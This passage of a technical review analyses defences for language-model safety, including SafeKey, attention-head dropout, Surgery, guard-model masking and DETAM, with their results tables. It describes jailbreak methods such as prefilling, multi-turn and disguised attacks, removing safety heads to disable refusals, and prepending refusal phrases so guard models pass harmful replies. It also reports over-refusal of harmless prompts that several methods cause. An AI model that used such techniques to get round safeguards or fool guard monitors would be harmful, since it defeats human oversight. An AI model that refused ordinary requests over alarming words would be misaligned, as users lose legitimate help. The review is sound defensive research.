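heads loss = −Σᵢ βᵢ · [y · log Sᵢ + (1 − y) · log(1 − Sᵢ)], with β₁ = β₂ = 0.5

The errors of both heads feed back into the model. Differentiating the loss shows how strongly they act on the last-layer hidden state of a single token in the restatement:

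gradient = β₁ · (S₁ − y) · w₁ / (|X| + |U|) + β₂ · (S₂ − y) · w₂ / |U|

Here w₁ and w₂ are the heads' weights, and |X| and |U| are the lengths of the request and its restatement in tokens. If the request has 350 tokens and the restatement has 50, the joint head divides its effect on each token by 400, while the restatement head divides by 50. If the heads have equal errors and weights of equal size, the restatement head acts eight times as strongly on each restatement token. Without the restatement head, a long request could dominate the average.

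The restatement head still has indirect access to the request, because the model attends to X while computing the hidden states of U. The other objective, query-mask modelling, blocks that route. It hides X from the model's attention and trains the model to produce the key sentence from the restatement:

masking loss = −Σₜ log P(kₜ | M, U, earlier tokens of K)

where kₜ is a token of the key sentence and M is the mask in place of the request. The ordinary loss uses P(kₜ | X, U, earlier tokens of K) instead. A model can make that loss small while ignoring U, since X already contains whatever U repeats. With X hidden, the model can only learn from U whether the key sentence should voice concern.

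The full objective is

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.2 · (heads loss) + 0.2 · (masking loss)

Zhou and colleagues found that introducing the extra terms early could interfere with ordinary learning, so they added them after 60% of training. For the 8B and 14B models, which were trained for five passes through the data, that meant the last two passes. They discarded the heads after training, so the finished model needs no extra parts.

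Neither term defines harm, so the heads can lower their loss with any cue that separates the 1,000 harmful queries from the 915 harmless ones. Hiding the request also doesn't remove words that the restatement repeats. A model asked how to kill a Python process will probably write "kill" in its restatement too.

### What each term contributed

The researchers tested the models on six sets of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each reply, including its reasoning, from 1 to 5, and only a score of 5 counted as harmful. The table gives the average rate of harmful replies over the six sets.

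| Training | 7B | 8B | 14B | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.6% | 23.2% | 17.6% | 22.1% |
| With the heads | 18.5% | 16.7% | 11.6% | 15.6% |
| With masking | 24.8% | 22.3% | 14.2% | 20.4% |
| With both | 17.8% | 16.3% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The heads alone cut harmful replies by about 6.5 points, masking alone by 1.7, and both together by about 7.1. Masking therefore added only about half a point once the heads were in place, although Zhou and colleagues describe the objectives as complementary. Masking alone reduced harmful replies by 3.4 points in the 14B model and by less than one point in the smaller models.

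The paper's headline reduction of 9.6 points covers four of the six sets: harmful requests from real users, disguised requests, multi-turn attacks and prefilling. Ordinary fine-tuning had already brought the rate of harmful replies on the other two to 3% or less, which left little room for improvement. Disguised requests improved the most, with the 7B model's rate falling from 42.0% to 22.4%. When attackers prefilled 20 tokens of a harmful reply, their success rate against the same model fell from 29.8% to 16.5%. SafeKey's training data contained no recovery examples like those Qi and colleagues used against this attack.

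Masking also gives the model extra practice at writing key sentences, which might have explained its benefit. As a control, the researchers trained on the key sentences again with the same weight but left the request visible. This barely improved safety, so hiding the request seems to matter, though the gain from hiding it is small.

The position of the heads also mattered. Using only one of the two heads gave worse results than using both. In the worst variant, the joint head averaged over every token, including the rest of the reply. Zhou and colleagues infer that early safety signals matter most. Another possible reason is that a head can predict the label from a refusal once the refusal is part of its input, so training does little to make the model recognise harm in the request.

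To test whether the heads changed the model's hidden states, the researchers trained a detached version of the heads whose errors could not feed back into the model. They also switched off the rest of the training, so the hidden states stayed fixed. The detached heads' loss barely changed, while the ordinary heads' loss was consistently lower. The feedback therefore made the labels easier to read from the hidden states.

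The detached heads learned surprisingly little, given that linear probes in other studies easily separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They may not have had enough training. With 1,915 examples in batches of 128, the last two passes through the data contain only about 30 steps, and the learning rate was low. The comparison also uses the training loss, so it doesn't show whether the model learned to strengthen a signal of harm or a surface cue.

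### Does the decision depend on the restatement?

Zhou and colleagues looked for evidence in the model's attention. For each token in the key sentence, they added up its attention to every token in the restatement, then averaged over the key sentence:

attention from K to U = (1/|K|) · Σ over i in K, Σ over j in U of attention(i, j)

The SafeKey paper measured attention in the last layer of the 8B model, averaged over its heads, on 40 harmful queries, half of them disguised. SafeKey training raised attention from the key sentence to the restatement and left attention to the request about the same. The change is in the intended direction, but one layer and 40 queries are a small sample.

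More attention to the restatement also doesn't necessarily give it more influence on the decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that very different attention patterns could produce equivalent predictions, and that attention weights often had no correlation with how sensitive the output was to each input. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reports many cases in which the item with the most attention had little effect on the decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. They found that the alternative attention patterns did poorly on a diagnostic test, so the patterns a model learns may still be informative. Much of this debate concerned older recurrent networks.

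Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention directly in more recent model designs to test its effect on predictions. They raised attention to function words and punctuation by 16% to 24% in small language models. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, and in OPT-1.3B the gains and losses cancelled out. They confirmed the increase only over short distances, and attention to an article or a comma may matter less than attention to a description of a crime. Still, their experiment shows that a model's attention can change substantially with almost no effect on its output.

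Zhou and colleagues measured attention but did not intervene on it. A more direct test of SafeKey would be to block attention from the key sentence to the model's restatement of the request and check whether the trained model refuses less often. Removing the harm from the restatement while leaving the request unchanged would test the same thing. The masking control is better evidence than the attention measurement because it at least shows that training on the restatement alone changes behaviour.

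### Alarming words and long conversations

Models trained with SafeKey refused more harmless requests that contain alarming words, although they should refuse fewer if SafeKey made them rely less on wording. The table shows how often models complied with the safe prompts in XSTest and how often multi-turn attacks succeeded.

| Test | Model | No safety training | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
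| Compliance, safe XSTest prompts | 7B | 94.4% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Compliance, safe XSTest prompts | 8B | 96.8% | 82.6% | 78.2% |
| Compliance, safe XSTest prompts | 14B | 97.4% | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Multi-turn attack success | 7B | 42.0% | 44.8% | 37.8% |
| Multi-turn attack success | 8B | 42.7% | 48.3% | 39.9% |
| Multi-turn attack success | 14B | 37.1% | 37.1% | 30.8% |

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that safety training can make models misread sensitive phrases in harmless queries. They attribute this to the small number of borderline cases in the data, and say that SafeKey's stronger reaction to unsafe signals makes the misreading worse. They argue that such queries are rare in practice and that general ability matters more. SafeKey's average score in mathematics, coding and general knowledge was within 0.2 points of ordinary fine-tuning's. But the XSTest result is more relevant to which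 cues a model uses, because it suggests that SafeKey strengthened responses to alarming words as well as to harm. Zhou and colleagues did not report XSTest results for the heads and masking separately, so either could be responsible.

SafeKey lowered the success of multi-turn attacks by only 3 to 6 points compared with the models before any safety training. The gains look better next to ordinary fine-tuning, at 6 to 8 points, but ordinary fine-tuning did not help against these attacks and made two of the models more vulnerable. The researchers note that the harmful context in these conversations is very long, and suggest adding reasoning examples from such conversations to the training data.

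### Later comparisons disagree

*Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeKey with ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1 and found nearly the reverse of the original results. In the 8B model, prefilling succeeded 33.1% of the time against SafeKey and 24.0% against the STAR-1 model. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 51.8% and 33.8% of the time, respectively. But SafeKey complied with 80.0% of safe XSTest prompts, compared with 72.6% for the STAR-1 model. The 7B results followed the same pattern.

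Different baselines may explain much of the disagreement. The SafeKey models complied with safe prompts about as often in this comparison as in the original paper, but the STAR-1 models were much stricter than the fine-tuned models Zhou and colleagues had used, with compliance 10 to 12 points lower. A stricter version of ordinary fine-tuning may therefore block more attacks than SafeKey, but also wrongly refuse more safe prompts.

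On Qwen3, a different family of models, SafeKey did better than STAR-1 on safety but worse on ability. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retrained SafeKey on Qwen3 with the original code. Average attack success was 9.4% for SafeKey and 16.2% for STAR-1 in the 8B model, and 8.1% and 17.4% in the 14B model. But the 8B model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 57.3% to 41.9% with SafeKey and did not change with STAR-1. The original experiments had shown no comparable loss, though they did not use this test.

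### Deciding before the restatement

In SafeKey, the decision comes after the model has restated the request. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, argue that something goes wrong earlier, at the first token the model generates. They compared the DeepSeek models with ordinary chat models from the same families. From each chat model, they derived a refusal vector for every layer by disabling 200 attention heads that contributed to refusal. They then measured how strongly each token's hidden states pointed along these vectors:

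refusal strength at token t = average over layers of (hidden state at t · refusal vector)

The chat and reasoning models behaved somewhat alike while reading harmful requests. At the first generated token, the chat model's refusal strength stayed high, while the reasoning model's dropped sharply. Measured as a percentage of the average size of the scores, the gap widened by 189% in the 8B pair, 100% in the 14B pair, and only 20% in the 7B pair.

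The researchers then made the models begin their reasoning with the single word "Safety", which cut harmful replies from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model. Longer safety phrases were mostly no better. Adding the refusal vectors at the first token cut the rates to 7.4% in the 8B model and 15.0% in the 7B model.

The drop in refusal strength may not explain why the models fail. Refusal strength in the 8B model also fell on harmless requests. Yang and colleagues had selected the 200 heads by their effect on whether a reply opens with "Sure" or "I", so the measure may partly track the opening word. Most of the models' replies began with "Okay" or "Alright", including many that later refused.

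Yang and colleagues also trained a single artificial token, called SafeToken, to sit at the end of every prompt. This changed only 4,096 parameters in the 8B model. Attack success on StrongReject, a set of plain harmful requests, fell from 37.3% to 2.2%. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.2% to only 11.6%, compared with 25.2% after full fine-tuning on STAR-1. But disguised requests still succeeded 23.2% of the time against SafeToken, compared with 7.8% after full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that such attacks interfere with the model's recognition of harm before it starts to write, and that a better opening to the response can't restore that recognition.

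An auxiliary head can also train recognition at this earlier stage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, propose a method called PreSafe, which reads the decision from the request alone. They first record which queries a safer teacher model refuses. The teacher can be the same model with its reasoning switched off, since they found that safety got worse only when reasoning was on. They train a small classifier to imitate these refusals, then use its estimated probability of refusal, p′, as the target for a linear head on the reasoning model:

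total loss = main loss + λ · [−p′ · log p − (1 − p′) · log(1 − p)]

Here p is the head's own estimate, computed from the hidden state averaged over the request. The main loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason as usual about harmless ones.

In the 7B DeepSeek model, PreSafe cut attack success on StrongReject from 66.0% to 5.4%. For harmful requests rewritten by another model, the success rate fell from 59.3% to zero. These rates aren't directly comparable with SafeKey's, because PreSafe trained on about 5,000 harmful queries covering many attack styles. PreSafe's labels record whether a teacher refused rather than whether the query was harmful, so the model may learn the teacher's mistakes about alarming words.

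SafeKey did not test a head that used only the request, so it is unclear how much the restatement adds to what a head could learn from the request.

### When the first judgement does not last

A correct key sentence doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Zhou and colleagues saw the original 8B model raise a safety concern early in its reasoning and then answer anyway. Mao and colleagues found that this is common when they had a language model check the reasoning behind harmful replies to disguised requests. The reasoning had identified the risk in nearly 80% of Qwen3-32B's harmful replies and 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. In more than half of these cases, the model decided that adding a warning was enough. In most of the rest, it reasoned its way to a harmless interpretation of the request.

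One of their remedies adds a self-check at the end of the flawed reasoning and computes the training loss only on the self-check and the answer, so the model doesn't learn to imitate that reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, this method let 11.5% of attacks succeed on average, slightly more than SafeKey, but kept the average score on reasoning tests at 80.8%, compared with 73.5% for SafeKey.

Yun and colleagues instead train on the reasoning and the answer separately. A language model scores the safety of each part in several sampled replies, and the loss makes the safer versions more likely. When the loss covered both parts, prefilling attacks on the 7B DeepSeek model succeeded 1.7% of the time and multi-turn attacks 11.9% of the time. Training on the answer alone left most of the weakness in place, with success rates of 57.0% and 46.2%.

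Sometimes the harm is not yet apparent when the model restates the request, so a key sentence at the start of its reasoning comes too early. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests requests whose harmful aim becomes clear only when the model combines fragments of a long text. Two safety-tuned versions of the 7B DeepSeek model, one trained on STAR-1, did better than the original but still did not refuse reliably. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 41.2% in one and 36.4% in the other.

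### Writing the decision down

In *ShallowDefend*, the model writes a line assessing the user's intent and a line deciding whether to comply before each reply. Reinforcement learning rewards only the last turn of a conversation:

reward = 1 if the decision matches the conversation's known label and the reply is not empty, otherwise 0

The reward does not depend on how the assessment is worded, so no judge has to score the wording. The harmless training conversations matched the harmful ones in form and length, which removes two surface cues the model might have used.

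| Average over five multi-turn tests | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, original model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| Safe replies, new format without training | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| Safe replies, after training | 90.4% | 93.4% |

These gains are far larger than SafeKey's in multi-turn conversations, but *ShallowDefend*'s training data consisted entirely of such conversations, while SafeKey's had none. Attacks written by people were still the hardest to resist. Llama replied safely to 58.5% of them and Qwen to 75.2%. All the attacks followed fixed scripts, so none adapted to the trained model.

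False refusals rose sharply. On XSTest, refusals of safe prompts rose from 10.0% to 20.4% in Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% in Qwen. On XSB, another over-refusal test, they rose from 30.0% to 54.4% in Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% in Qwen. The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, which is hard to reconcile with both models refusing more than half the prompts in XSB.

Two ablations in Llama help separate the effect of the written account from that of the decision. Both used a version of the method in which the model could also redirect the user safely and an outside classifier provided the reward. Removing the decision line reduced safety the most, leaving the model less safe against human-written attacks than it was before this training. Removing the assessment line reduced safety much less. The paper reports both that over-refusal rose without the assessment and that the model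 refused less overall, so the effect on false refusals is unclear.

SafeKey's ablations show a similar pattern. In both methods, explicit training to label requests as harmful or harmless seems to provide most of the protection, and the model's own account of the request adds less. *ShallowDefend*'s forced-decision experiments can't show how much less, because they replaced the assessment and the decision together. Testing whether the decision follows from the assessment would require changing the assessment alone and letting the model decide again.

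## What do dropping, penalising and masking attention heads achieve?

Attention heads carry information from the request to the tokens where a model settles on a reply, so training can also act on the heads themselves. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, a paper from 2024, gave researchers a reason to try this. Switching off a single head in Llama-2-7B-Chat made the model answer 16 times as many harmful queries. *SafeSeek* (2026) gives the formula for that paper's score, which measures how much removing a head lowers the probability of a refusal:

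importance of head h = average over harmful prompts x of max(0, P(refusal | x) − P(refusal | x, h removed))

A head can score highly by responding to harm or to an alarming word. Changing how many heads take part in a decision therefore may not change which cues the decision depends on.

### Dropping heads at random

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, trained models to refuse while half of their heads were switched off. They began by measuring how far refusals depend on a few heads. For each harmful prompt, they took the output o of every head at the last token and measured its size along the refusal direction r:

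score of a head = |o · r| / ‖r‖

The researchers then switched off the highest-scoring heads and used the guard model Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies. They tested 50 harmful prompts on four chat models from 2023 and 2024, each with 784 to 1,024 heads. Switching off a moderate number made the models much more harmful. With 50 heads switched off, for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a detailed answer to a request it had previously refused. Some heads ranked near the top for every prompt.

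The score ignores the sign of a head's contribution, so a head that strongly discourages refusal ranks as highly as one that strongly encourages it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small share of heads in reasoning models discourage refusal. The score also tends to rank heads that help produce a refusal above heads that detect harm. *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, by Chu, Sun and Weng, identifies these two groups separately. Huang and colleagues did not compare their chosen heads with random ones. Yin and colleagues made that comparison for Llama 2 and Llama 3, and their results support the same conclusion.

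The training method, attention head-level dropout, works as follows. Whenever the model trains on a harmful request, each head in every layer has a 50% chance of being off. The heads that stay on have their outputs doubled, which keeps the total about the same on average. Harmless requests use all the heads:

loss = α · (cross-entropy on harmful requests, half the heads off) + (1 − α) · (cross-entropy on harmless requests, all heads on)

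Huang and colleagues set α to 0.2. If a refusal needed eight particular heads, all eight would be on in only one of every 256 random draws. The model can lower its loss only by learning to refuse with whichever heads remain on. After training, every head is on again.

The training data consisted of the 256 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' recovery training and a set of Alpaca instructions, all paired with the model's own replies. The table shows the share of harmful replies under four attacks, before and after training.

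| Model | Genetic search | Hierarchical genetic search | Optimised suffix | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38% → 0.7% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

Harmfulness also rose more slowly in the trained models as the researchers switched off more heads, so refusals did depend on a larger set of heads. Scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 2.5 points.

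These improvements are large, but the paper has no control trained on the same data without dropout, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from dropout. A model already gives its own replies a high probability, so training on them without dropout would probably have changed it little, which makes dropout the more likely cause. Huang and colleagues say that lower dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3 could cause overfitting and reduce general ability, but they report no attack results for those rates.

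The paper also doesn't explicitly say whether the researchers re-optimised the attacks against the trained models. They ran each attack's published code, which would normally run a new search for each model, but they kept the original settings and did not design an attack to get around dropout training. The random-search attack is called "Adaptive" because it fits its prompts to the target model, but it is a weaker test than an attack built with the defence in mind.

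The way the researchers counted successes may also have lowered the rates. Each attack used its own test of success during the search, and Llama Guard 3 rechecked the results afterwards. If a search stopped early on a reply that only looked harmful, the recheck would count the attack as a failure, even though a longer search might have succeeded.

Dropout changes which components process a request, but nothing in its loss trains the model to distinguish harm from the words that accompany it. The model can satisfy the loss by spreading detection of an alarming word across enough heads that any half of them can still detect it. The over-refusal results suggest that reliance on wording stayed about the same. Refusals of difficult OR-Bench prompts rose from 79.1% to 81.1% in Llama 2 and fell by between 0.1 and 2.4 points in the other models. Dropout avoided the large increase in refusals of harmless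 requests that some refusal training causes, but Llama 2 still refused about four in five of these prompts.

### Penalising attention to the sink token

Dropout training is meant to help a model resist attacks on the prompt. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, instead try to preserve safety when a company fine-tunes its model on a customer's data, some of which may be harmful. Their penalty acts on attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention from most tokens, even when it has little meaning. Sinks occur in many attention heads.

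To find the sink token, Liu and colleagues add up the attention each position receives from all other tokens across all heads, and choose the position k with the highest total. The sink value of head h on a text X is the average attention that the other tokens give to k in that head:

α_h(X) = average over tokens i other than k of attention from i to k in head h

They then compare two sets of examples. Both contain harmful prompts, but one pairs them with harmful answers and the other with refusals. The sink divergence of a head is the difference between its sink values on the two sets:

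d_h = α_h(harmful answers) − α_h(refusals)

The training loss penalises only positive differences:

total loss = cross-entropy on the customer's data + λ · average over heads of max(0, d_h)

The function max(0, d) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the sink token on harmful answers and 55% on refusals. Its divergence is 0.05, and in a model with 1,024 heads, the head adds about 0.015 to the loss at the paper's setting of λ = 300. Once the two percentages are equal, the head adds nothing to the loss, and the penalty doesn't push it any further.

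The researchers tested this on 1,000 examples, 10% harmful and the rest school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They compared it with six other defences, including Qi and colleagues' constraint on the first words of a reply. The table also includes Lisa, which alternates between the customer's data and safety data, and SafeGrad, which removes the part of each update that conflicts with a safety objective. Each cell gives the rate of harmful replies, then accuracy on mathematics.

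| Fine-tuning method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.6% / 64.7% | 27.3% / 77.0% | 27.3% / 90.7% |
| Constraint on first tokens | 17.6% / 67.6% | 13.7% / 81.7% | 18.3% / 90.2% |
| Lisa | 14.8% / 69.5% | 32.2% / 74.9% | 17.2% / 86.4% |
| SafeGrad | 18.5% / 65.3% | 9.5% / 80.4% | 17.3% / 90.5% |
| Surgery | 8.9% / 68.5% | 8.2% / 77.1% | 11.3% / 89.7% |

Surgery had the lowest rate of harmful replies in all three models. It beat the best alternative by 5.9 points in Llama and Qwen but by only 1.3 in Gemma, where SafeGrad scored 3.3 points higher than Surgery on mathematics. The penalty increased training time only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.24 hours. The harmful examples in the customer's data came from the same collection as those used to compute the penalty, which probably made the task easier. The Llama model still did much better with Surgery than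 with any other defence on HarmBench and SorryBench, two sets of harmful requests from other sources.

Surgery's results depended on the training settings. In Llama, a learning rate ten times higher raised the rate of harmful replies under Surgery to 23.3% and cut mathematics accuracy to 6.2%, though most other defences also failed at that learning rate. In Qwen, raising λ from 300 to 500 nearly doubled the rate of harmful replies, to 22.2%.

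To explain the benefit, Liu and colleagues hypothesise that heads with positive sink divergence are the ones that learn harmful behaviour. Part of their evidence is that such heads became more common when the customer's data contained more harmful content. In models trained with Lisa, the number rose from 553 with no harmful data to 580 when half the data was harmful, a small increase of about 5%.

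In a more direct test, *Surgery* switched off attention heads after fine-tuning. According to the figure's caption and the argument built on it, switching off heads with positive divergence made the model less harmful. One sentence in the text has this reversed, probably by mistake, because the conclusion drawn from it holds only if the caption is right. The lay summary on the paper's conference page also describes the method as suppressing heads associated with harm.

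Another of their experiments weakens the hypothesis. They replaced the sink value with the size of each head's output and applied the same kind of penalty. The two measures put about half of the heads in different groups, roughly what chance would produce, since each measure splits the heads about evenly. Yet with λ tuned, the alternative penalty reduced harmful replies in Llama to 9.4%, compared with 8.9% for Surgery. The difference was larger in Gemma, at 11.6% compared with 8.2%. At least in Llama, any penalty that makes the model process harmful answers and refusals differently may provide most of the benefit, whichever heads it affects.

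Surgery also doesn't teach a model which requests to refuse. Both sets of examples contain harmful prompts, so the penalty never compares a harmful request with a harmless one that uses similar words. The penalty changes how heads process different kinds of reply, which may differ in length and style as well as in harm. Liu and colleagues reported no test of over-refusal, and in one of their two examples of a successful refusal, the model refuses a question about tying someone's shoelaces together without them noticing.

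### A refusal phrase that misleads guard models

Researchers can target components more precisely when they know which surface cue causes an error. *When Refusal Looks Safe* does this for refusal phrases in guard models. Developers often collect safe training replies from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful replies from models without safety training. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for guards, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, another set, only 114 of 19,750 such refusals are labelled "harmful". A guard trained on this data can do well by treating refusal wording as proof that a reply is safe.

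The correlation is spurious because a reply can include a refusal and still give harmful information. To test whether guards rely on it, the researchers tried three refusal phrases at the start of each of 282 harmful replies, leaving everything else unchanged. They counted a failure if any of the three changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they repeated the test with three phrases that contained no refusal.

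| Guard model | Training data | Failures, refusal phrases | Failures, control phrases | Failures, refusal phrases, after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
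| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% | Not masked |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% | Not masked |

WildGuard flagged only 67.4% of the harmful replies without the refusal phrases, so adding them reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Qwen3Guard 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B failed only about two percentage points more often with refusal phrases than with control phrases, so most of their failures may reflect a general sensitivity to added text.

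The effect on WildGuard grew as the phrase became more complete, from 4.6% for a fragment to 21.4% for the full sentence. So the guard seems to respond to something close to the meaning of a refusal, even though that meaning doesn't determine whether the reply is harmful. The effect also appeared when the phrase came in the middle or at the end of a reply, whereas in chat models with shallow alignment the first few words matter most.

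Some guards also label whether a reply is a refusal. When a phrase changed WildGuard's verdict on harm, it also changed the refusal label 62% of the time, compared with only 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B. In most of its failures, Qwen3Guard 8B judged the reply harmless without changing its label to a refusal, so the two judgements must depend on partly different computations.

### Finding and removing the responsible components

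The researchers adapted a masking method from *SafeSeek* to find those computations. They froze the guard's weights and gave each attention head and each feed-forward neuron a gate controlled by a trainable number t. The gate is open when σ(t) is above 0.5 (when t is positive) and closed otherwise. This abrupt switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of σ(t) instead.

The gates define two complementary versions of the guard. The retained version runs with every component whose gate is open. The complementary version runs with only the components whose gates are closed. Training gives the two versions different jobs:

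loss = 10 · (retained version's error on correct outputs) + (complementary version's error on mistaken verdicts) + 10 · (share of components with closed gates)

The mistaken verdicts are the guard's own outputs on up to 300 harmful replies whose label changed when the researchers added a refusal phrase. The correct outputs come from 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary replies that comply, and including them helps preserve what the guard already does well. The last term keeps the complementary version small. The researchers then permanently removed the components in that version, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the gated components, depending on the guard.

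In the five guards that give a verdict without writing out reasoning, the retained version never trained on a reply with an added phrase, so its improvement came from losing components and not from practice on the test. The two GuardReasoner models write their reasoning first, so the researchers used a different comparison for them. For each harmful reply, they chose one refusal phrase that changed the verdict and one that did not, and used the resulting outputs as the mistaken and correct examples. These two guards kept the highest failure rates after masking.

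Across the seven masked guards, average failures fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Training had used phrases only at the start of a reply, but failures also fell from 7.7% to 2.3% for phrases in the middle and from 12.2% to 2.8% for phrases at the end. Average failures on two other datasets fell by a similar proportion. However, the researchers tested the masked guards with the same three phrases they had used to find the masks. They had tried three other refusal phrases on the original guards, but did not report results for the masked guards on those phrases. The experiment therefore shows that the improvement carries over to new positions and new content, but not whether it carries over to new wording.

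The masks may also have made some guards more likely to call any reply harmful. Every mistaken verdict in training was "unharmful", so the complementary version could meet its training objective partly by always favouring that label, and removing it would push the guard towards "harmful". Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77% of ordinary harmful replies, up from 64%. But the reported scores imply that its precision, the share of flagged replies that were actually harmful, fell from about 70% to 56%, and that WildGuard's fell from about 87% to 81%.

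A general shift towards calling replies harmful can't explain the whole improvement. In the two Qwen3Guard models, masking cut failures to almost zero with little change in how many harmful replies the models caught. The guards that label refusals still recognised 96.9% of genuine refusals on average after masking, down from 98.9%. Repeating the test on the unmasked guards with a lower threshold for calling a reply harmful would show how much the shift contributes.

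The masks also show that attention heads are only part of the mechanism. Removing only heads from WildGuard left failures at 16.0%, even with 11% of the heads gone. Removing only neurons brought failures to zero, but the guard then caught just 30% of harmful replies. A combined mask, which removed 0.5% of heads and 8.6% of neurons, worked much better. This fits the earlier finding that feed-forward layers account for most of the effect when an alarming word moves Qwen3.5-4B towards refusal.

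Unlike dropout and Surgery, masking makes a guard model rely less on a particular cue in the text. This works only because the researchers knew the cue and could generate examples in which that cue caused errors.

More varied training data may prevent the problem. The guards trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it failed about as often with refusal phrases as with control phrases. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies, many of which explain the harm, offer other help or change the subject. Many of these replies contain no stock refusal, so refusal wording identifies a smaller share of the safe replies in the training data. The comparison is only suggestive, because these guards differ from the others in more than their training data, but it agrees with Kim and Kim's finding that varying or removing stock refusal statements makes chat models rely less on alarming words.

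### Changing attention while the model runs

Dropout, Surgery and the masks all change a model before anyone uses it, but attention can also be changed during use. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention gradually moves away from the unsafe part of a request as an attack changes the text around it. Li, Jiang and Wei (2025), in *DETAM*, try to move it back without further training.

They first look for the heads that matter. In a set of attacked prompts, they mark which tokens state what the user really wants and which belong to the attack. For each head, they compare the average attention per token:

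S = (attention to request tokens − attention to attack tokens) / attention to request tokens

For each head, the paper averages S over prompts that the model refused and subtracts the average over prompts that it answered. A large difference means that the head focuses on the request when the defence works and on the attack text when it fails. The paper gives the selection threshold with opposite signs in two places, but its explanation fits only the selection of heads with a large positive difference.

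For each new prompt, DETAM uses a language model to write a short statement of the user's underlying intention, which locates the request tokens. In the selected heads, it then multiplies the attention weights on those tokens, by 5 in the main experiments, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If the request tokens would have received 10% of a head's attention, they now receive about 36%. DETAM changes the weights only for the first few tokens of the reply. The published formula can't be quite right, because it multiplies attention-mask entries that are normally zero for every token the model can see.

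DETAM cut the average success rate of five attacks from 46.0% to 1.2% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 81.8% to 4.0% in Vicuna-13B, a model without specific safety training. Li and colleagues measured these rates by matching refusal phrases, but got similar results when they used GPT-4o as a separate check. On a set of attacks based on those of real users, the success rate measured with GPT-4o fell from 5% to 0.5% in Llama 2 and from 32% to 10.5% in Vicuna.

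Li and colleagues changed the attention itself, so their results are better evidence of its effect than SafeKey's measurements of attention. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* likewise found that altering the attention weights of safety heads substantially changed a model's output, while scaling the heads' outputs did not.

Which heads are modified seems to matter less than which words they emphasise. Li and colleagues tested a random-search attack that succeeded 96% of the time against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Modifying the heads they had selected in Llama 2 cut this to 4%, so the selection carried over to a newer model. But modifying random heads still cut it to 22%, so most of the benefit came from emphasising the user's actual request.

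DETAM, like SafeKey's query-mask modelling, reduces the influence of role-play and other text surrounding the request. Query-mask modelling does this by training the model to decide from its restatement of the request. Neither method removes an alarming word from the request itself, and DETAM may increase that word's influence by drawing more attention to it. With DETAM, Llama 2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 32.0% to 66.4%. Its refusals of difficult OR-Bench prompts fell from 92.3% to 85.7%, but the original rate left little room for an increase.

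*Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2025) describes a method that calculates how strongly each input token affects the model's tendency to comply, then shrinks the vectors that represent the most influential tokens. It doesn't need a statement of the user's intention, and it leaves the attention heads unchanged. It could also weaken words that legitimately make the model comply, such as those that show a request is harmless.

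Li and colleagues took some of their attack prompts from a public collection, so those prompts were not optimised against DETAM. Tests with adaptive attacks would also need to target the step that identifies the user's intention, because DETAM would emphasise the wrong words if that step failed. This step roughly doubles response time when the same model performs it, though Li and colleagues suggest that a small separate model could do it with less computation.

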